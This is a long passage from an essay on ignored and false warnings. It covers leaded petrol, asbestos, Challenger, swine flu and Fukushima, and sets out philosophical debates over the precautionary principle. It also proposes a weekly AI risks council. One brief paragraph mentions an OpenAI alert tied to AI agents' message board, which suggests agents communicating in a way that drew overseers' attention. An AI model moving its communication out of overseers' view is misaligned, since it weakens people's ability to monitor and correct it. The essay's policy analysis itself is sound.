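Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory Ethyl, DuPont and GM had paid to set up, was the leading authority on lead in those years. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, calls him the industry's designated spokesman. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with men who did other jobs in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and could not be doing much harm. Critics pointed out that the whole plant was contaminated. If both groups have absorbed a poison, the difference between them will look small however dangerous the poison is. Kehoe eventually accepted this criticism and went to a remote Mexican farming village for a cleaner comparison. He found lead there too, in the food and the utensils, and took it as confirmation of his original conclusion.

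The mistake stood until 1965, when Clair Patterson, a geochemist from outside the field, published his measurements. He had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples while working out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in minerals. He and his colleagues examined Greenland ice, ancient mummies and deep-sea tuna, and calculated that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. The levels Kehoe called normal were typical only of people exposed to modern pollution. The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper, and he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. After Patterson refused research money from Ethyl, he lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

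*Manufactured doubt* is the practice of exaggerating real gaps in the science to delay a decision. In the 1970s, researchers linked moderate levels of lead in children's blood to lower IQ. *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA* lists the industry's responses: lead did harm only at the high levels found in obvious poisoning, the body could get rid of smaller amounts, children got most of their lead from paint, and poisoning was a disease of poverty. The claim about paint was partly true, which made it more useful to the industry. Each claim took years of research to test, and the companies kept selling the lead additive for petrol in the meantime.

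This kind of doubt is easy to produce when little public money goes to studying hazards. Over two decades, the EU spent about €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, but only about 3% of that on possible hazards, according to the European Environment Agency.

The American phase-out began partly for a reason unrelated to health. GM had sold its share of the business in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that its new cars would clean their exhaust with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered reductions on health grounds in 1973, about 51 years after Clark's warning. The industry claimed in an advertisement that removing the lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, but the EPA estimated 30,000. The manufacturers won in court but lost on appeal in 1976. The United States completed the phase-out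 in 1995.

The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points because of leaded petrol, or roughly two and a half points per person.

Company resistance explains most of the delay over petrol, but less of the delay over asbestos. Between 1898 and 1918, British officials had the inspectors' reports on asbestos but did not follow them up, and their inaction did not depend on an industry campaign.

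### The Challenger launch

Organisations can also persuade themselves to ignore a warning even when everyone involved wants to avoid the disaster. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers at a NASA contractor had warned that cold weather could weaken that seal, according to the Oman Observer essay on AI warnings.

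The night before, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged the evidence, Thiokol's managers conferred in private, and the company withdrew its advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that his side had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally a contractor had to prove it was safe. Howard had shifted the burden of proof in much the same way in 1925.

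After years studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Her explanation starts in 1981, when engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any erosion. The engineers investigated, calculated that the ring could lose much more material and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on later flights fell within what they had already accepted. When the damage was worse, they did new calculations and accepted that too. Each decision looked reasonable next to the one before, and nobody went back to the original expectation of no damage. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*.

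OpenAI's June alert may be a small example. Staff had already found the agents' message board, so they had a familiar explanation for the alert. A familiar anomaly is easier to dismiss than a new one, though one repetition is weak evidence of a habit.

### Signals, noise and hindsight

Historians of intelligence are more forgiving of people who miss warnings. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter showed that American officials had plenty of information before Japan attacked in December 1941, including decoded Japanese diplomatic messages. But the few clues that pointed to Hawaii were mixed with many that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Wohlstetter called the true clues signals and the rest noise. After the attack, people could see which clues had mattered and forgot how much noise had surrounded them.

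Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence is often ambiguous, leaders interpret it in light of what they already believe, and an agency that warns more readily will also raise more false alarms. Suppose an office receives 1,000 warnings a year, of which 10 are true. If its analysts pass on 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, the minister will receive 9 true warnings and 99 false ones. Only one in twelve will be true, so the minister may stop paying attention to them.

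A collection of warnings that proved right can make them look clearer than they were at the time. Deane named asbestos as one of four dangerous dusty trades, and nobody in 1898 could have foreseen mesothelioma. The Challenger engineers gave a specific warning but argued it confusingly, with charts that showed bad O-ring damage on the coldest launch and some damage on a warm one. The presidential commission later found that the pattern becomes obvious only when the undamaged flights are included. All four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damaged O-rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. The engineers had access to those figures but only a few hours to think of using them.

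Officials had decades to deal with asbestos and lead. Repeated warnings about asbestos specified the material, the workers and the part of the body affected. Some people understood the warnings and acted on them at the time. North American insurers, with their own money at stake, turned asbestos workers away in 1918, and New York State banned leaded petrol after the deaths in 1924. Officials could also have acted before they knew which warnings were true, by tracing nine workers from one room or paying for the research that the Surgeon General's committee had requested. The difficulty of telling true warnings from false ones might excuse the British government for not restricting asbestos in 1898, but it does not excuse the failure to investigate.

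### A weekly AI risks council

Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, thinks the same mistake is happening with AI. In her August 2026 essay, printed in the Oman Observer, she proposed that the federal government hold a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the signals was, and what the government should do now if it were true.

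Each meeting would produce a classified assessment listing the evidence for and against each scenario, what the council didn't know, and steps to reduce the risk. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says this would need no new agency or law. She had run a similar partnership on cyber threats, and in her view it lacked a regular schedule and someone who had to act on the results.

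The council would help most with scattered information and unclear responsibility. A ministry could hardly keep a new disease from the health department for 17 months if both had to discuss it every week. Easterly's question would also lower the evidence barrier, since members would have to plan for a danger before anyone had proved it. If the council listed the gaps in its knowledge each week, the official would be less likely to mistake a lack of research for a sign of safety.

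It would do much less about company influence. The companies would supply much of the information and help the council interpret it. The official could order government tests, but without a new law a company might refuse to hand over an unreleased model. In response to the Hugging Face incident, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called for more government capacity to evaluate AI risks, along with more alignment research, better risk management inside companies and a freer flow of information. An independent capacity to evaluate risks would make the council much more useful.

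Secrecy is another weakness, because classified assessments would give the public nothing to campaign about. Britain tightened its asbestos rules in the 1980s after a television documentary about a dying woman, and a public campaign helped end its use of leaded petrol. Betts's problem would also arise, because a council that looks for the most dangerous plausible story will produce 52 a year. The official would need a record of how earlier scenarios had turned out to know how seriously to take the next one.

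Leaded petrol also shows that one responsible official can do little without independent evidence. The Surgeon General received the warning in 1922, questioned the manufacturer, called the conference and appointed the committee, but then left the research to the industry.

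## The precautionary principle and its critics

In 1912 and again in 1917, British officials took no further action on asbestos because they thought there was too little evidence. The precautionary principle is partly a response to decisions like these. West Germany used an early form of it, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in its environmental policy in the mid-1970s. The principle had appeared in at least 14 international documents by the time the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003).

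US officials have been warier of the idea. In 2002 one of them, John Graham, said his government supported precautionary approaches but considered a universal precautionary principle "mythical", like a unicorn. In practice, neither Europe nor the United States is always more cautious. Europe has been stricter about hormones in beef, and the United States about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations.

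### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that every version has the same three parts. The *damage condition* describes the harm people fear. The *knowledge condition* sets how much they must know about it. The *remedy* is what they should do when both conditions are met.

Three well-known versions of the principle differ in all these parts. Governments agreed on the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the Wingspread Statement in 1998. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explained how the Commission, which proposes EU laws, intended to apply the principle.

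| | Rio Declaration (1992) | Wingspread Statement (1998) | EU guidelines (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to health or the environment | Effects on health or the environment that may exceed what the EU has chosen to tolerate |
| Knowledge | A threat, without full scientific certainty | A threat, even if some causes and effects remain unproven | A scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot settle the risk |
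| Remedy | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, chosen openly after a look at all the alternatives | Anything from a research project to a ban, subject to conditions |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On those who propose the activity | On the producer in some cases, but not as a general rule |

The Rio Declaration permits early action by ruling out lack of proof as a reason for delay. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon objects that a government could comply with a rule this weak without ever taking a precaution. Sunstein calls such versions a truism, though he admits they have a use. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. Under the Rio wording, British officials could still have declined to restrict asbestos in 1912, but they would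 have needed a reason other than lack of proof.

The Wingspread Statement goes further, because it calls for action. Some versions of the principle also specify the action. Richard Stewart, an American law professor whose classification Sunstein uses, describes one that keeps an activity some distance below the level at which anyone has found harm, another that requires the best available technology, and a third, the strictest, that prohibits the activity. Under the last two, people who want to carry on as before must show that there is no appreciable risk.

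The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that defenders of this shift in the burden of proof usually mean that a company must show its product is safe to an agreed standard before selling it. Critics sometimes take the shift to require proof of absolute safety, which nobody can provide. Without the shift, opponents would have to show danger to an agreed standard before anyone could stop the product. EU law already puts the burden on companies for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For most other products, users or public authorities have to demonstrate the danger, and the European Commission shifts the burden only case by case.

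The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's risks. A company that can sell a product until somebody proves harm has little reason to look for harm. Making the company prove safety gives it a reason to do the research, but it may then control the results, as the makers of leaded petrol did, so a regulator would also need someone independent to check the work.

### Limits in European and trade law

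The EU's ban on some antibiotic growth promoters allowed judges to decide how little evidence could justify a precautionary ban. Farmers were feeding healthy animals virginiamycin, which belongs to a family of antibiotics that doctors also use. Denmark banned it after its veterinary laboratory warned that bacteria could become resistant to the whole family and that this resistance could pass to people. Danish doctors were not yet using these drugs, so the risk was a future one.

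The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded in July 1998 that the antibiotic virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It wanted figures on how much antibiotic resistance passed from livestock before attempting a full risk assessment. That December the Council, which represents the governments of EU member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics anyway, as an interim measure. Pfizer, the only maker of virginiamycin, sued over the ban.

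The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban on virginiamycin in September 2002. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the judges required the Council to support its concern with the scientific data available at the time, but not to prove that the risk was real. They held that no authority may act on a purely hypothetical risk "founded on mere conjecture". In Pfizer's case, three studies linked the use of virginiamycin on farms to resistance in people, which is almost impossible to reverse.

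The Council could depart from the committee's opinion because the committee only gave advice. An authority that does this must give reasons at least as scientific as the opinion it rejects. It also needs as thorough a risk assessment as the circumstances allow. Because the principle applies only when scientists can't complete the assessment, the court accepted that an incomplete one is enough if officials can tell from it whether the danger exceeds what they consider acceptable.

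Measures also have to be *proportionate*. The Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a judgment from the same day about another of the four antibiotics, gives the test:

- The measure must be suitable for its purpose and go no further than necessary.
- If several measures would work, the authority must choose the least burdensome.
- The disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

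The Commission's guidelines list milder options to consider before a ban, such as reducing exposure, tightening controls or advising the people most at risk. The Commission also warns against judging proportionality only by immediate effects. If a harm takes ten or twenty years to appear, it has to be reduced when people are exposed. For decades, officials did not apply this reasoning to asbestos, which benefited its manufacturers.

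Proportionality is a weaker restraint than it sounds. The authority chooses how much risk society should accept, and in farm policy judges will overturn a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. The test therefore limits the means an authority uses more than the level of safety it aims for.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, adds a duty to keep gathering evidence. Under Article 5.7, a country that lacks sufficient evidence may restrict a product provisionally, based on the relevant information it has. It must then seek the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. In the Commission's reading, a reasonable time depends on how fast the science advances, but tight budgets and political priorities do not justify delay. A restriction could therefore last for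 many years, as long as the research continues. By contrast, US authorities in the 1920s let sales of leaded petrol continue and neglected the research.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein has no quarrel with the weak versions, and he considers the Commission's guidelines mostly sensible. His target is a strong principle that obliges governments to regulate every possible risk to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues as follows:

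1. The strong principle forbids any course of action that creates a possible risk of this kind.
2. Leaving a technology alone may create such a risk.
3. Restricting it may also create one, because people lose its benefits or turn to something worse.
4. So the principle forbids restricting the technology, leaving it alone and everything in between.

Sunstein gives many examples of the third premise. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but keep useful ones from people who need them. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency feared that a strict limit on arsenic in tap water would force some water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig wells containing even more arsenic. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people, and one radiation specialist complained that nobody had weighed the resulting anxiety, depression and suicides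 against the harm the move prevented.

Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to many people to give guidance only because they notice some of the risks and miss others. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so a new danger worries them more than missing out on a new cure. They also tend to think of nature as benign, worry about hazards that come easily to mind, and overlook the side effects of regulation. He wants regulators to look at all the risks together, including those their own measures create.

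Defenders mostly reject the first premise, that the principle applies to every possible risk. Hardly any official version does, and the Rio Declaration covers only serious or irreversible damage. Alan Randall, an economist who wrote a 2011 book on risk and precaution, adds that Sunstein treats the risks of acting and of not acting as if they were usually equal. The *Late Lessons* histories suggest that they often are not, although the collection favours warnings that proved right, and precaution has also led to mistakes.

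Sunstein did not invent the strong version, however. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate committee that decision-makers should prevent activities with a risk of significant damage "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, this standard would stop almost anything, including many safety measures. Sunstein's argument defeats this version, but against narrower ones it shows only that a regulator must also count the dangers of the remedy.

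### Gardiner's conditions for avoiding the worst

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version of the precautionary principle in 2006. He began with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because maximin ranks outcomes, it cannot forbid every option, unlike Sunstein's strong principle, which does.

Used everywhere, maximin would be absurdly timid. Suppose option A is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while option B is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects A. If things had a 99% chance of going well, B would be worth 14.9 on average and A only 6.99. Gardiner therefore borrowed conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and restricted the rule to cases in which

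- people cannot work out how likely the outcomes are, or can do so only very insecurely;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- all the outcomes they consider are realistic.

The decision about leaded petrol at the 1925 conference comes close to meeting these conditions. Nobody knew how likely exhaust fumes were to poison the public. The possibility was realistic, because the additive had already killed factory workers, and mass lead poisoning would have been unacceptable. Blending petrol with alcohol would have guaranteed a tolerable result, because engines would have run well, though on more expensive fuel. The case fits the second condition least well, since General Motors and many drivers cared a great deal about cheap fuel. Applying Gardiner's rule here therefore requires judging that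 saving money on petrol matters little compared with the chance of poisoning a population.

The fourth condition is that the disaster must reach some minimum level of plausibility. The philosopher Hopster notes that writers on precaution broadly agree on this requirement, though they have several names for it. It resembles the EU court's ban on conjecture, but neither specifies exactly how plausible a disaster must be.

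Philosophers also disagree about which option is the cautious one. Sven Ove Hansson's example is a lake that seems to be dying. Adding a chemical, iron acetate, might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. One group of scientists thinks that the chemical would save the lake, another that the lake will recover anyway, and a third that it will die whatever anyone does. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5:

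| | Chemical saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing because its worst result is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Another rule, *minimax regret*, compares each result with the best possible result in the same circumstances. The largest shortfall is 5 points for adding the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so this rule favours adding it. Hansson prefers maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits.

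Gardiner's conditions would probably rule out maximin here, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is a dead lake, which few people would call acceptable. His version of the precautionary principle works best when at least one option has an acceptable worst outcome.

### Steel's consistency test

The philosopher Daniel Steel answered Sunstein by proposing that a precaution pass the same test as the hazard. In his version, the precautionary principle may not recommend a measure that it would also recommend against. If a plausible theory that a chemical causes harm is enough evidence to restrict it, a plausible theory that the restriction would cause equally serious harm is enough to count against the restriction.

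To apply Steel's version, a regulator would first choose a safety target, such as preventing extra deaths from cancer, and treat a failure to meet it as the damage. They would then look for the least demanding knowledge condition that does not make the principle contradict itself. If they acted on any danger that somebody can imagine, they would have to rule out every measure, as Sunstein showed, because somebody can always imagine a measure backfiring. So they would raise the requirement, perhaps to a danger with a known mechanism and some supporting data, until it no longer blocked every precaution. They would then choose the cheapest of the measures that pass.

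When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, an appeals court objected that many of the likely substitutes were known to cause cancer. Sunstein uses the case to show that a ban can itself violate the precautionary principle. A ban would fail Steel's test if it let manufacturers switch to equally dangerous materials, but could pass if it also controlled the substitutes.

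Companies could abuse the test by predicting terrible side effects to defeat a measure, much as the lead industry exaggerated how much oil unleaded petrol would waste. The test guards against this because a company's prediction has to meet the same standard as the original warning, but a regulator would still need the staff to check the figures.

Steel has shown that a precautionary rule need not contradict itself, but he leaves the choice of safety target to the people applying it, so a consistent rule can still protect the wrong things. If the target covers cancer but not poverty, a measure that bankrupts a town will look harmless.

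### Peterson's proof

Martin Peterson, a philosopher of decision theory, claimed in 2006 to have proved that no serious version of the principle can work as a decision rule. He showed that a formal version conflicts with conditions that most decision theorists consider part of rational choice. Much of the conflict comes from two ideas:

- *Precaution*: if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, choose the one that is less likely to do so.
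- *Trade-offs*: a small enough increase in the chance of catastrophe can be balanced by better results if the catastrophe does not happen.

Suppose one plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise changes nothing. Another has a very slightly higher chance but would end malaria. Precaution requires the first plan, however small the difference in risk. But if trade-offs are possible, ending malaria must make up for some small enough difference, so nobody can consistently accept both precaution and trade-offs. The full proof also assumes that people can rank all the options from best to worst.

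Randall replies that Peterson tested the principle in the wrong conditions. The proof assumes that people can list every outcome, rank them all and compare their likelihoods. People who can do that have little need for a precautionary principle, because ordinary risk management is enough. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, a reply published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, also challenges the trade-off condition. Some values may be incommensurable (they share no common scale), so extra wealth, however great, may not offset an increased risk of mass death. The debate continues in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, where the philosopher Rush Stewart (2025) re-examines Peterson's results with both kinds of case in mind.

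A simpler option for defenders of precaution is to drop the demand that the smallest difference in catastrophic risk must always decide the matter. People accept slightly higher risks of death for modest benefits whenever they drive to a better restaurant. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) describes a form of risk-avoidance that gives worse outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others, and that can be used even when the probabilities are known. Such a rule avoids the conflict because it allows trade-offs, but it makes precaution a cautious form of cost-benefit analysis rather than a replacement for it.

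### Nuclear power or fossil fuels

Sunstein's example of nuclear power is a hard test for all these versions of the precautionary principle, because acting and not acting could both be catastrophic. A country that bans nuclear reactors removes the danger of a major accident at home, but if it burns more coal instead, it adds to global warming and air pollution.

The Rio Declaration does not settle the choice, because a minister could cite it in favour of closing reactors or of building them. Shifting the burden of proof doesn't help much either, because neither a reactor's owner nor a coal plant's owner could show that there was no appreciable risk. The burden would probably fall on whoever wanted to build something new, which would protect existing plants regardless of their fuel. The Commission's guidelines are more useful because they would require officials to compare the consequences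 of a ban with those of not imposing one, and to consider milder measures such as stricter safety rules for reactors.

Gardiner's version gives no answer if coal and nuclear power are the only choices, because the worst outcome of either could be unacceptable. In 2003 Sunstein mentioned solar and wind power as alternatives but pointed to doubts about their cost and feasibility. Solar panels have since become far cheaper. In a country that could replace both coal and reactors with renewable energy and storage, the worst realistic result might be expensive or less reliable electricity. Gardiner's rule would then favour renewables if people could live with that result, though unreliable electricity may be unacceptable for a hospital.

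Steel's version does give an answer, because it counts against a ban on reactors that would increase the use of coal. The evidence that burning coal warms the planet is at least as strong as the evidence that a modern reactor could fail catastrophically, so the harm from coal would also meet any knowledge condition loose enough to justify the ban. The same version could support stricter reactor safety rules, as long as they did not make nuclear power so expensive that electricity companies went back to coal.

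If every measure against one catastrophe made the other more likely, Steel's test would block them all. The government would then have to estimate, at least roughly, how likely each catastrophe was and how much harm it would do. It could also fund the development of a third source of power, so that a later government would not face the same choice.

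## False alarms and the cost of precaution

Critics of precaution say it produces many needless rules. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, for example, blames campaigners and the mass media for frightening people about new products when Americans were healthier than ever. While preparing the first *Late Lessons* volume, the European Environment Agency's editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. Researchers later searched for such cases themselves.

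### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that had been described as false alarms. They searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Nearly a third of the cases appear in the American Council's review. For each case, they first checked the conclusions of international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then those of national agencies, and used individual journal articles only if neither had reviewed the question.

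They counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Authorities must have imposed a measure, such as a ban or a compulsory label, because they suspected a risk. Later evidence must also have given at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. The full list in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 update, divides up as follows:

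| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Authorities imposed no measure | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States made all four mistakes. From 1977 it required a warning label on saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think saccharin does not cause bladder cancer in people. In 1968 it withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, and it approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s. Expert committees have since found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture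 decided to have more maize planted because it expected a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the crop again. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. The fourth mistake was the 1976 swine flu programme.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their low count depends heavily on how they define one. If authorities had acted in all 32 unsettled cases and half of the suspected risks turned out not to exist, the total would rise from 4 to 20. Some of those cases may never be settled, because showing that something is harmless is much harder than showing that it is harmful. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

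The definition also leaves out false warnings that did harm without leading to regulation. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, but many British parents believed the warning, and vaccination rates fell. The case does not count under the definition because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but an estimate of the total harm from false warnings should include them.

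Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised how the researchers had identified real risks. In his view, they counted many uncertain dangers as real although nobody had shown any harm. For instance, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. He argued that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

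In the 2013 update, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They say their method is transparent so that others can repeat it, and they remain confident that genuine false alarms are rare in the literature. This does not answer Cox's complaint that the criteria are biased in one direction. But moving a case from "real" to "unsettled" would leave the count of false alarms at four, and the classification of some of the 28 hardly depends on the criteria. Critics had listed ozone depletion, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as false alarms. The study is good evidence that such lists are unreliable, but weaker evidence that false alarms are rare.

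### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill with flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a swine flu virus in him and three other recruits. It resembled the virus blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 probably had no immunity to it. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, so it could pass from person to person. Health officials looked for it in the surrounding area, at other army camps and abroad, but found no sign that it had spread.

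Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) wrote *The Swine Flu Affair*, a reconstruction of what happened next, at the request of Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977. Many flu specialists believed that a major change in the virus always led to a pandemic, and some expected a pandemic about every eleven years. The last had come in 1968. Both theories rested on only a few pandemics.

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody mentioned a figure. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, and got no answer. David Sencer, the CDC's director, and his staff had discussed storing it the day before and rejected the idea, because air travellers could spread flu across the country quickly, while a vaccinated person needs two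 weeks to develop immunity.

Sencer then wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommending enough vaccine for the whole population. He gave the government two weeks to decide, because manufacturers needed to secure eggs to grow the vaccine in. The warning became more alarming as it moved up through the government. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". One of President Ford's advisers remembered thinking of the memo as "a gun to our head", since it would leak if Ford rejected its recommendation.

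On 24 March Ford asked a room full of scientists and health officials whether to go ahead, and every hand went up. Alexander had not been invited, and one of the experts who attended later regretted not objecting. Ford went straight from the meeting to the press room and announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child".

The programme soon ran into trouble. Trials showed that children needed two doses. Manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for side effects, and Congress did not pass the necessary law until August. Meanwhile, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections, and nine states suspended the programme, although the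 vaccine had not caused the deaths. By mid-December, more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Only one new case with no known direct link to pigs had appeared, in Missouri.

In late November doctors in Minnesota reported that several vaccinated patients had Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. Early data suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among vaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. The government suspended vaccination on 16 December, and the mass programme never resumed. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2022 review, estimates about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean more than 400 extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg's estimate of one death per two million people vaccinated implies about 20 deaths. Federal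 and state governments spent roughly $124 million on the programme, and Hansen and Tickner estimate that the 4,100 lawsuits that followed cost about $100 million more.

Ordering the vaccine could have been a good decision even though the result was bad. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. Suppose vaccination could have prevented half the cost of a similar pandemic. Spending $135 million on it would then have been worthwhile on financial grounds alone if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 7%. Some of the advisers' private estimates were higher than that and some were lower, but counting the lives at stake strengthens the case for ordering.

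The case for vaccinating people before a second outbreak was much weaker. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer's memo combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers needed an order in March, but the government could have announced that injections would start only after another outbreak of a stated size. Waiting would have saved little money, because making the vaccine accounted for about $100 million of the estimated cost. But it would have exposed people to the side effect only if another outbreak occurred.

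They found other faults in how officials reached the decision:

- Specialists trusted their theories too much.
- Several advisers also wanted to show the value of preventive medicine.
- Health officials were so keen to make politicians do the right thing that they oversold the danger.
- Too few people questioned the science or asked whether the plan was practical.
- Nobody set out in advance what evidence should make the government reconsider.
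- Officials handled the press badly and gave little thought to the CDC's reputation. For example, they did not prepare the public for coincidental deaths like those in Pittsburgh.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the programme they had led. They argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, and that officials feared the virus would spread faster than people could be vaccinated if vaccination began only after it had spread. They concede, however, that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate". The programme took eleven weeks to reach about a fifth of the population, which gives their argument some support. But sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months if swine flu had reappeared. More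 people would probably have come forward in that case too, though this was never tested.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

A precaution can also do more harm than good when the hazard is real. The four false alarms exclude such cases by definition, but six of the 88 cases involve a trade-off between risks. In one that ended well, scientists found in the 1970s that nitrites in bacon could form substances that cause cancer, but nitrites also prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. In 1978 US officials kept nitrites legal but ordered producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within about a year of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the cancer-causing substances.

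After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident of March 2011, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating, and electricity companies replaced their output with fossil fuels, which raised prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths in Japan's largest cities between 2011 and 2014, compared with about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. They concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

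World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* claims too much in its headline. To know whether the shutdown did more harm than good, researchers would have to compare the deaths it caused with those the other reactors might have caused if they had kept running. Suppose there was a 5% chance of an accident that would have killed 20,000 people. The shutdown would then have prevented 1,000 deaths on average, fewer than it caused. At 10%, it would have prevented 2,000. Nobody in 2011 could have estimated that probability with confidence, because the Fukushima accident had just shown that engineers' assumptions about safety could be badly wrong.

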